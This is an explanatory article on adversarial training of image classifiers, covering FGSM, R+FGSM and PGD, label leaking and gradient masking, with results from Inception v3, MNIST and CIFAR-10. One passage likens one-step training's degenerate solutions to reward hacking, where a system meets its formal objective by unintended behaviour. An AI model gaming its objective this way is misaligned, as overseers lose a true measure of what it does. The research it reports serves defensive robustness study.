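# Adversarial training with FGSM, R+FGSM and PGD: robustness, its costs and gradient masking

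## Adversarial examples and the idea of training on them

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models, above all image classifiers, harder to fool. During training, an attack makes small changes to the inputs, chosen to do the most harm, and the model has to learn the correct answer anyway. The method goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate network misclassify an image. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Related attacks are older, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, mentions work from 2004 on evading spam filters. NIST also counts adversarial training among only three classes of defence that have held up. The other two, randomised smoothing and formal verification, are meant to provide mathematical proofs of robustness.

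Versions of adversarial training differ mainly in how they alter the inputs. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, R+FGSM adds a small random step before it, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. More steps take more computing time, so it matters a lot whether one step is enough.

### Classifiers and their two gradients

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable weights, written together as θ. Given an image x, it returns a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest probability. A loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly that output fits the correct label y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to y. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%.

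Training lowers the loss using the gradient with respect to the weights. This gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly while the image stayed fixed. Training moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite the gradient, then repeats this with the next images.

An attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The weights stay fixed and the image varies, so the gradient has one slope for each pixel value. The slope is positive if brightening the pixel would raise the loss and negative if darkening it would. Changing the pixels in the directions that raise the loss makes the classifier worse on that image. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a neural network, can compute the gradient with respect to either the weights or the input with little compute.

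### How much an attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input altered within a fixed limit so that a model gets it wrong. Without the limit, anyone could change a classifier's output by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Most work on the methods discussed here lets each coordinate change by at most ε, called the perturbation budget. This is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the change and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value of its entries.

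Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets a value of 100 become anything from 92 to 108, a shift of about 3% of the full range. The same budget appears as 8 in papers that keep pixel values on the 0 to 255 scale. A change this small is hard to see in a single pixel, but every colour value can change by the full budget at once, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the vulnerability to thousands of tiny changes that all push the output the same way and add up to a large change.

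The budget must also be small enough that the original label stays correct. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label, so the 70% accuracy must have come from testing with a weak attack.

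Real attackers need not respect any such cap. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) accepts that resisting small capped changes does not imply resisting realistic attacks, but it defends the cap as a minimum requirement because a model that fails against capped changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. The cap is also exact, so two laboratories can measure the same thing.

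### Test sets and the meaning of robust accuracy

Five collections of labelled images recur in this literature.

- MNIST: 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and frogs.
- CIFAR-100: the same number and size of photographs, in 100 classes.
- Tiny-ImageNet: 200 classes from ImageNet, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.
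- ImageNet: over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

MNIST is an easy dataset for robustness because its pixels are nearly all black or white, so a classifier can tolerate large changes in brightness. Researchers commonly test it at a perturbation budget of 0.3, almost ten times the 8/255 usual for CIFAR-10. A defense's success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that it will work on photographs.

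Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a named attack, at a named budget, has altered them. The attack has to be named because attackers differ in what they know. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls the full description of an adversary a threat model and divides it into goals, capabilities and knowledge. In most of the experiments on adversarial training, the adversary's goal is any wrong answer, and its capability is to change each coordinate of an input to the trained model by up to ε. The adversary's knowledge varies between attacks. A white-box attack uses the target model's own weights and gradients, while in a transfer attack the attacker computes the altered input on a different model and then tries it on the target.

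Measured robustness depends on which network's gradients the attack uses. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples at 8/255, and it reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images. A seven-step PGD attack using the network's own gradients (a white-box attack) cut that to 50.0%. Accuracy was 64.2% when they computed the attack on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they used one trained only on clean images. Testing with only the last attack would have made the network look almost fully robust. White-box accuracy has risen since. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained a smaller network on PGD examples without extra training data, averaging its weights over the course of training. It reached 82.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 55% against ten-step PGD. The leading models on public leaderboards score higher still, increasingly with the help of huge sets of generated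 training images.

White-box tests are therefore the norm. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives two reasons: they permit the strongest attacks, and a defence that relies on secrecy fails once the secret is known. The strength of a white-box attack also depends on how much computation it uses. A single-step attack computes one gradient with respect to the input and moves once, while a multi-step attack recomputes the gradient after each small move and usually does more damage.

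### The training goal

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on unaltered inputs small. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. With the weights held fixed, the inner maximisation finds the allowed change δ that most raises the loss on one image x with label y. This is exactly the attacker's problem. The outer minimisation chooses the weights θ that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over images drawn from D, the source of the data. Similar formulas have a long history in statistics and robust optimisation, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, 2026) still uses this one as the standard statement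 of the goal.

The formula is attractive because it does not refer to any particular attack. If the worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no change within the budget fools the model on that image, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. Earlier defences had mostly targeted specific known attacks, so a new attack might still defeat them.

The maximum in the formula is hard to compute. A neural network's loss has many local maxima as a function of δ, and no known method is guaranteed to find the highest one in reasonable time. Training instead uses an attack that finds some harmful change, where the loss may be well below the true maximum. The loss that training reduces is therefore an underestimate of the maximum, and how far it falls short depends on the quality of the attack.

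### The training loop

In practice the two halves of the formula alternate.

1. Draw a batch of labelled images from the training set.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack each image, looking for a change within the budget that raises the loss.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and move the weights one step to reduce it.
4. Draw the next batch and attack it with the new weights.

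The update in step 3 treats the best change δ as a constant, even though δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, where the gradient at a true maximiser gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because their functions have kinks and the attack finds only an approximate maximiser. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during PGD training.

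The loop resembles data augmentation, the common practice of adding shifted, cropped or mirrored copies of the training images. Pan and Yao, for instance, use random crops and flips alongside every attack they test. Such copies are the same for every network, so one could prepare them all in advance. An adversarial example, however, is computed from the current weights and may lose its effect after some hundreds of updates, so the loop keeps producing new ones. Szegedy and colleagues already mixed a continually renewed pool of adversarial examples into the training data, though their attack was too slow for large experiments. The purpose also differs, because augmentation imitates variation that the model will meet in ordinary use, whereas adversarial examples almost never occur by accident.

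Random noise takes less computation to generate than FGSM examples, but training on it gave little or no protection against FGSM when Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST, with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel. A network with no special training got 89.4% of FGSM examples wrong. Training on noise left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, while training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, so a noisy image is seldom harder to classify than a clean one. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) later reported the same negative result for noise on ImageNet. The 17.9% needs some caution, since FGSM was used for both training and testing.

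### Mixed batches and fully attacked batches

The loop above trains on attacked images only. The early papers kept some clean ones. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised a weighted sum,

$$\alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

with α = 0.5, an initial guess that worked well enough for them to leave it alone. Setting α to 0 gives the fully attacked version that Mądry and colleagues used, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, point out.

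On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues controlled the mixture of clean and attacked images by setting the number of attacked images in each batch of 32 and the weight of each one in the loss. They usually attacked 16 images and gave each a weight of 0.3, so the attacked half of the batch made up less than a quarter of the total weight. They also varied the number of attacked images, using a single-step attack for both training and testing.

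| Attacked images per batch of 32 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the single-step attack, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Four attacked images in 32 already brought most of the gain in robustness, without lowering clean accuracy. Beyond 16, robustness stopped improving and clean accuracy kept falling. The case for mixing clean and attacked images looks strong, but only for a weak attack.

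In principle, the min-max objective does not need a separate term for clean images. Leaving the image unchanged is one of the allowed changes, so the worst-case loss is always at least as large as the clean loss, and reducing the worst-case loss lowers the upper bound on the clean loss. Adding clean images can still be useful because users care about accuracy on ordinary inputs and may accept somewhat less robustness to improve it. Gonçalves notes that TRADES and MART, two well-known later variants, also combine clean and attacked inputs. The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness remains. In Pan and Yao's comparison of more than twenty methods, some of those with the highest clean accuracy were among the weakest under strong attack.

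### When the inner search is weak

Kurakin and colleagues also tested their ImageNet network against an attack it had not trained on. At a budget of 8/255, the network classified 74.5% of images correctly under the single-step attack used in training, about three points below its accuracy on clean images. Under a many-step version of that attack with the same budget, its accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network with no adversarial training. Small changes that fooled the network still existed, but the single-step attack no longer found them.

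Single-step training does not always fail so completely. In Pan and Yao's 2026 runs on CIFAR-10, FGSM training kept 37.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, compared with 50.5% for PGD training with averaged weights. For every method, they tested the version of the network that had done best against ten-step PGD on held-out images, so a collapse late in training would not lower the score.

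The training loss falls when the network becomes more robust, but it also falls when the attack gets worse at finding damaging perturbations, so the loss alone cannot show which has happened. The choice between one attack step and many therefore depends on what a network learns when the inner maximisation is solved poorly.

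## Training on one-step FGSM examples

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014. It simplifies the inner maximisation by replacing the loss with a linear approximation, for which the worst allowed change to the input has a simple formula.

### Deriving the formula

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and gᵢ for its entry at coordinate i. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

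$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. The limit applies to each coordinate separately, which means the attacker can also choose each δᵢ separately. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is ε, and where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|, which is the most it can contribute. The altered input is therefore

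$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

and the approximated loss rises by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g.

Only the signs of the slopes matter. A pixel with a tiny slope moves by the full ε, just like a pixel with a steep one, because the attacker gains nothing by moving it less. If the limit were on the total Euclidean length of the change, the best change would be proportional to the gradient. The attack needs one forward and one backward pass through the network.

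### A worked example

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled +1 and −1, computes a score w·x + b and predicts +1 if the score is positive. For an input x with label y, its logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), which is small when the score has the same sign as y and is large in magnitude. In this example, w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = 0, x = (0.3, 0.1, 0.2), y = +1 and ε = 0.2.

The score is 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the classifier is right. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is −0.354w, or about (−0.71, 0.35, −0.18). FGSM shifts each coordinate of x in the direction of the sign of the matching gradient entry.

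| Coordinate | Weight | Input | FGSM change | Altered input | Share of score before | Share of score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.1 | +0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The score falls by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7, from 0.6 to −0.1, and the prediction flips. The loss rises from 0.44 to 0.74. Of the eight ways to move all three coordinates by 0.2 up or down, only this one makes the score negative, so random noise is a poor substitute for it.

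The straight-line approximation gives a loss of only 0.69 because the logistic loss curves upwards. FGSM has still found the worst allowed change, since the loss depends on x only through the score and no other change within the budget lowers the score further. FGSM therefore solves the inner maximisation exactly for logistic regression.

If a linear model has n weights with an average size of m, FGSM with budget ε moves its score by εmn, which grows with the number of input coordinates even when ε is small. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

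### Adversarial training without an attack

Since the worst case for a linear classifier is known exactly, its adversarial training goal needs no attack at all. The worst-case loss on one example is

$$\ln\!\big(1+\exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x+b))\big).$$

In the worked example the exponent is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, which gives 0.74 again. (The 2014 paper prints the formula with y multiplying ε‖w‖₁ as well, which is correct only for y = +1.)

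The expression looks like L1 regularisation, a standard method that adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep the weights small, but the adversarial term sits inside the logarithm, so its influence depends on how well the classifier is doing. If ‖w‖₁ grows slightly while the score stays the same, the adversarial loss grows at a rate of ε times the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label after the attack. In the worked example that rate is 0.2 × 0.525, or about 0.1. If the score were 6 instead of 0.6, the rate would be about 0.001. An L1 penalty would grow at rate λ in both cases.

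Adversarial training can therefore stop penalizing large weights once the classifier separates the classes by a wide margin. If the classifier is too simple to reach such a margin, the penalty persists and adversarial training makes a poor fit worse. Goodfellow and colleagues compared FGSM training with an L1 penalty on MNIST, using a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. FGSM training worked well at ε = 0.25. An L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of just 0.0025 kept the network's training error above 5%, and smaller coefficients did not improve its test accuracy.

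### FGSM training on MNIST

The linear approximation is no longer exact in a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues still expected FGSM to work, because modern networks are built largely from almost linear parts, which make them easier to train. FGSM did fool their undefended maxout network, whose wrong answers had an average confidence of 97.6%.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports FGSM training with an objective that weights clean and attacked loss equally. In a network with 240 units per layer, this training cut the error on clean test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer, overfitted slightly without adversarial training and had an error of 1.14%. Adversarial training lowered this to an average of 0.782% over five runs. The paper's best-known robustness result, a fall in FGSM error from 89.4% to 17.9%, was reported after this enlargement,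 so it does not describe the same network as the fall from 0.94% to 0.84%.

FGSM training improved accuracy on clean digits, but on ImageNet Kurakin and colleagues found that it reduced clean accuracy by just under one percentage point. They suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, so it helps a network that overfits a small dataset but hurts one that already struggles to fit a large dataset.

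When the trained MNIST network misclassified an FGSM example, its average confidence was still 81.4%. FGSM examples computed on the original, undefended network also fooled it slightly more often (19.6%) than examples computed from its own gradient (17.9%). Examples computed from its own gradient ought to be more effective, so that gradient was apparently a poor guide to which perturbations would fool it.

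The derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent on the weights cannot account for how the FGSM perturbation will change as the weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained with two attacks that avoid this problem, one that rotated the input slightly and one that added a scaled copy of the gradient. Both improved clean accuracy much less than FGSM did, perhaps because the altered images were easier to classify.

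### Scaling up to ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on 50 machines for about 150,000 steps. They found it important to mix clean and attacked images in the same batch because the network used batch normalisation, which rescales its internal values using averages over the batch.

They also varied the budget ε, because networks trained at a single ε became robust only to that value. They drew a new ε for each image from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 8/255, cut off at 16/255, and took the absolute value, so small budgets were more common than large ones.

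Their preferred attack was a variant of FGSM that pushes the image towards a wrong class instead of away from the right one. The target is the class that the network considers least likely, y_LL:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big).$$

The sign is negative because the attacker now wants to lower the loss, making the network more confident in y_LL. The attack still takes a single step and does not use the true label. A similar version picks the target class at random. Kurakin and colleagues compared networks trained on several different attacks, testing them with ordinary FGSM after 90,000 training steps.

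| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 36.7% |
| FGSM, true label | 74.9% | 83.2% |
| FGSM, predicted label | 76.4% | 40.0% |
| One step towards a random class | 76.4% | 72.5% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 72.2% |

The 83.2% is suspiciously high because it exceeds the same network's accuracy on clean images, and an attack should not raise accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues attributed this to label leaking, explained below, and chose the least-likely-class attack for their main experiments. The next table shows how the resulting network performed at 16/255. The many-step attacks used 20 steps of 1/255 each.

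| Attack at ε = 16/255 | Ordinary training | Least-likely-class training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Towards the least likely class, 1 step | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Towards the least likely class, 20 steps | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Away from the true label, 20 steps | 25.9% | 23.2% |

As it had at 8/255, the protection almost disappeared when the attacker repeated the training attack in small steps. Against the many-step attack on the true label, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

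In "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale", doubling the number of filters in every layer brought accuracy under single-step attacks close to clean accuracy, but none of the networks tested came near clean accuracy under many-step attacks. Training on many-step examples did not help either, which the paper suggests may have been because the networks were too small. Mądry and colleagues later got many-step training to work on smaller images.

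Recent single-step training can fail in the same way. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM from a random starting point. The network finished with 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under ten-step PGD. *SORA* (2026) also describes this failure, in which PGD accuracy falls to 0% while FGSM accuracy rises, as a known hazard of single-step training.

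### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with FGSM in a full-length run, accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on images attacked at 8/255, so the attack cut the number of errors by about half. When they trained and tested with the least-likely-class attack instead, accuracy fell under attack, as it normally does, from 77.3% to 73.4%.

Their explanation is that FGSM uses the true label to compute a simple, predictable change, which the network learns to recognise. With the linear classifier, for example, FGSM changes every image labelled +1 by −ε sign(w) and every image labelled −1 by +ε sign(w), so the change alone reveals the label. A linear classifier cannot use this pattern, because it always counts against the correct label, but a deep network is flexible enough to treat it as evidence for that label.

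He, Li and colleagues (2023) found direct evidence of this in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They took CIFAR-10 networks that had lost their robustness to many-step attacks during FGSM training, assigned each image a random label, applied the FGSM change for that label, and counted how often the network predicted that label. Guessing would match it 10% of the time, and a working attack should lower that rate, because FGSM is supposed to push the network away from the label. A network trained at 16/255 predicted the random label more than 90% of the time. At 8/255 the rate peaked at about 40%, possibly because a smaller change carries a weaker signal. He, Li and colleagues had switched off weight decay, a common form of regularisation, to make the failure easy to reproduce, so their figures show how far leaking can go but are weak evidence of how common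 it is.

Strictly defined, label leaking occurs on a single image when the network correctly classifies the adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the one made without it. Leaking can therefore occur even when attacked accuracy stays below clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST network from 2014 and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.3. These leaks had gone unnoticed because the attack caused far more errors than they prevented.

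For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommended avoiding single-step attacks that use the true label and attacking the label the network predicts instead. This is sensible because the attacked image then contains no information that the network did not already have. Using the predicted label works less well for training, where it raised accuracy under FGSM only from 36.7% to 40.0% in the comparison above. The small gain is surprising, since the predicted and true labels are the same for most images. For training, they recommended a random or least likely target class.

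### Label leaking is not gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradient no longer points to harmful changes that still exist near the input. Like label leaking, it makes a network look more robust than it is, and FGSM training can produce both. Wiyatno and colleagues list them as separate faults. Zhang and Wang (2019) also separate them in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, defining leaking by the information in the perturbation and masking by the usefulness of the gradient. A tester checks for leaking by changing the label that the attack uses, and for masking by searching for harmful changes in another way, such as taking more steps or using a different network's gradient.

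The ImageNet results are the best reason to distinguish the two. Training on the least likely class removed the visible sign of leaking, since accuracy on attacked images dropped back below clean accuracy. But the same kind of training left only 1.5% accuracy under the many-step attack, so preventing leaks does not make a network robust. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found that single-step examples computed on the adversarially trained Inception network did less damage even to undefended networks. Those networks had never had a chance to learn the patterns, so the examples themselves must have become weaker.

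Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with large perturbation budgets overfitted to those examples and had no resistance to PGD. They called this "label leaking" and attributed it to the narrow range of examples FGSM produces, but a narrow range could cause overfitting whether or not the examples reveal the label.

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on least-likely-class examples, so the training attack never used the true label. The network still scored higher on FGSM images at 16/255 (95.2%) than on clean images (92.3%). They traced this to the shape of the loss. A short way along the FGSM direction, the gradient pointed slightly against the gradient at the clean image, so moving further in the FGSM direction lowered the loss.

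That suggests attacked accuracy can exceed clean accuracy even if the network has not learned to decode a label. Na and colleagues nevertheless wrote that adversarial training is not the same as gradient masking. They argued that the network still exposes a gradient, which merely becomes distorted soon after the attacker starts changing the input. Under the definition used here, such a distortion counts as masking if it hides harmful changes. It did in this case, since many-step FGSM at only 4/255 cut the network's accuracy to 9.2%.

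## How one-step training teaches a model to mask its gradient

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. One of its examples is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. A tiny change to the image almost never changes that label, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. FGSM therefore cannot pick a direction, even though changes that would cause a wrong label still exist.

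*Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) illustrates gradient masking with a classifier that used to output "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" and now outputs only "airplane". Hiding the percentages removes the gradient, but the classifier still mistakes the same images for cats. An attacker can find such images by training a substitute model to imitate the classifier's answers and computing adversarial examples on the substitute. Papernot and colleagues sent only 800 queries each to digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, and FGSM examples from the resulting substitutes fooled them 96.2% and 88.9% of the time.

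In these early accounts, a masked gradient is close to zero. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) traces the name to defences that shrink the gradient during training. Later definitions, such as the one in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), also cover gradients that are large but misleading. Only the broader definition fits one-step training, because the gradients it produces are not small.

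Some masking is deliberate. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven defences presented at a leading machine-learning conference that year relied on masking, and it uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the defence's design makes masking unavoidable. In one-step training, the network learns to mask its gradient while its training loss falls as intended, without anyone building the masking in.

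### Two ways to reach a low training loss

Tramèr and colleagues explained this by looking at what one-step training actually minimises. The inner maximisation has gone, and a single point computed by FGSM stands in its place:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,L(\theta,\, x_{\text{FGSM}}(\theta),\, y)\,\big].$$

Cross-entropy loss cannot fall below zero, so any weights that bring this average close to zero are close to a global minimum. If the network is flexible enough, two very different kinds of weights can do so. With robust weights, the loss is low everywhere within the budget:

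$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\approx\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; 0.$$

With the other kind, which Tramèr and colleagues call a degenerate minimum, the loss is low at the FGSM point and high somewhere else:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\approx\; 0 \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The original min-max objective would be large for the degenerate weights, but the one-step objective is about the same for both.

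In ordinary training, the images are fixed, so the network can lower the loss only by classifying them better. In adversarial training, the weights also affect which altered image the network has to classify, because they determine the gradient used to alter it. If the loss curves within the perturbation budget, the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the loss at the point FGSM reaches.

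Training can find this solution even though gradient descent on the weights cannot account for how the FGSM perturbation will change. Each update lowers the loss at the point that FGSM currently selects and does not constrain the loss at other points. If an update happens to change the slopes of the loss at the image so that FGSM selects a harmless point, the training loss is low there, and later updates have almost no error left to correct.

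Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where an agent scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend. In one-step training, the formal objective is the loss on FGSM images, while the designer wants a network that resists every change within the budget. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) repeats the comparison and concludes from it that a defence may come to depend on masking even though its designers tried to avoid it. It also treats masking as a matter of degree, which fits the measurements below better than a yes or no.

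The argument shows only that degenerate solutions exist for flexible networks. A linear classifier has none, because FGSM finds its true worst case. Whether training a deep network leads to a degenerate solution is an empirical question.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an image has a single pixel, which the attacker may change by up to 8 units in either direction. The loss consists of straight line segments connecting four points.

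| Change δ | Loss | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 3.0 | 5% |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 90% |

The loss for the unaltered image is 0.3, and the slope there is (0.4 − 0.2)/1 = +0.2. The slope is positive, so FGSM moves the pixel to +8. The linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.3 + 0.2 × 8 = 1.9 there, but the real loss is 0.1, lower than for the unaltered image. At −8 the approximation predicts −1.3, which is impossible for this loss, and the real value is 3.0. The misleading slope covers a stretch one unit wide, a sixteenth of the allowed range, but FGSM measures the slope only at the unaltered image, which lies within that stretch.

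Training on this image will not repair the fault. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. That size is about 0.10 at +8 and would be 0.95 at −8. The prediction at −8 most needs correcting, and training on that image would push the score up about ten times as hard, but the image never enters the training data.

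An attacker can also reach −8 by using a different model. If that model's loss falls from left to right, its slope at zero is negative, so FGSM on it gives −8. The same change gives a loss of 3.0 on the original model. The attacker could also take the gradient at a random point, which is the idea behind R+FGSM. If that point is to the left of −0.5, the gradient gives the right direction.

An attack that takes small steps from zero would fail in this example because it would stop near the small peak at 0.5, and with only one pixel it has no way around. Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 coordinates, so a many-step attack has far more ways around a local peak. Such attacks did defeat the Inception network trained on one-step attacks.

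### Measurements on Inception v3

Tramèr and colleagues looked for this kind of distortion in the same network, which Kurakin and colleagues had trained on least-likely-class examples, and compared the network with an ordinary Inception v3.

| Measurement | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation ratio of the one-step attack | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine between one-step and many-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
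| Average gradient norm | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The approximation ratio, measured on 1,000 random test images, makes sense as the loss from the one-step attack divided by the highest loss that a many-step attack could find. Tramèr and colleagues write that the one-step attack gets "within 19% of the optimum loss" on the ordinary network, which literally means a shortfall of 19%, so a drop to 7% would be an improvement. But they treat the drop as a deterioration, and their MNIST results also support reading the figure as a ratio of losses. It fell from 17% to 0% and from 25% to 0% in two MNIST networks whose own FGSM examples had become almost harmless, and it was highest, at 49%, in an undefended network that they describe as very close to linear.

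On this reading, one step achieved about a fifth of the available loss on the ordinary Inception network and about a fourteenth after adversarial training. Even a fifth is low, so the linear approximation was already poor at this budget before adversarial training. The true ratios may be lower, because the many-step attack may have missed the maximum loss.

The cosine between two perturbations is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If both perturbations moved every coordinate by the full budget, a cosine of 0.13 would mean that their signs matched on 56.5% of the coordinates. A cosine of 0.02 would mean that they matched on 51%, close to the 50% expected from random signs.

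The trained network's gradient norm was 70% larger on average, which rules out the simplest explanation, that training had flattened the loss around each image. Goodfellow and Papernot had suspected such flattening a few months earlier, when they wrote that adversarial training "accidentally" performs a kind of gradient masking. An attacker who checked only for vanishing gradients would have found no sign of masking.

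Tramèr and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images, along the network's own signed gradient and along an adversarial direction taken from a different Inception model. The loss surface curved sharply very close to the image, and the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss further away. The approximation ratio also fell from 17% to 8% for Inception ResNet v2, a larger network that they trained in the same way.

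In another experiment, they took 500 correctly classified images and searched each for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that were partly aligned with the gradient and fooled the network. For the ordinary network, the search found more than 50 on 30% of the images. For the one-step-trained network, at budgets of 10 and above on the 0 to 255 scale, it found none on about 80% of the images and at least 90 on most of the others. Because the search relies on the gradient, a count of zero could mean either robustness or masking. Given the other measurements, masking is the better explanation for many of those zeros.

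In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) tracked this change while training a large CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples. After 4,000 updates, FGSM and PGD at 8/255 raised the loss by similar amounts, but after 60,000, PGD raised it much more. The loss also no longer rose steadily with the FGSM budget, much as in the one-dimensional example, where the loss peaks at 0.5 and then declines. When they trained the same architecture on PGD examples, the two attacks raised the loss by similar amounts throughout training.

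The newest measurements are finer still. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a smaller CIFAR-10 network with FGSM and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, and accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. (The 0.82 is not comparable with Inception's 0.13, since the networks, budgets and attacks all differ.)

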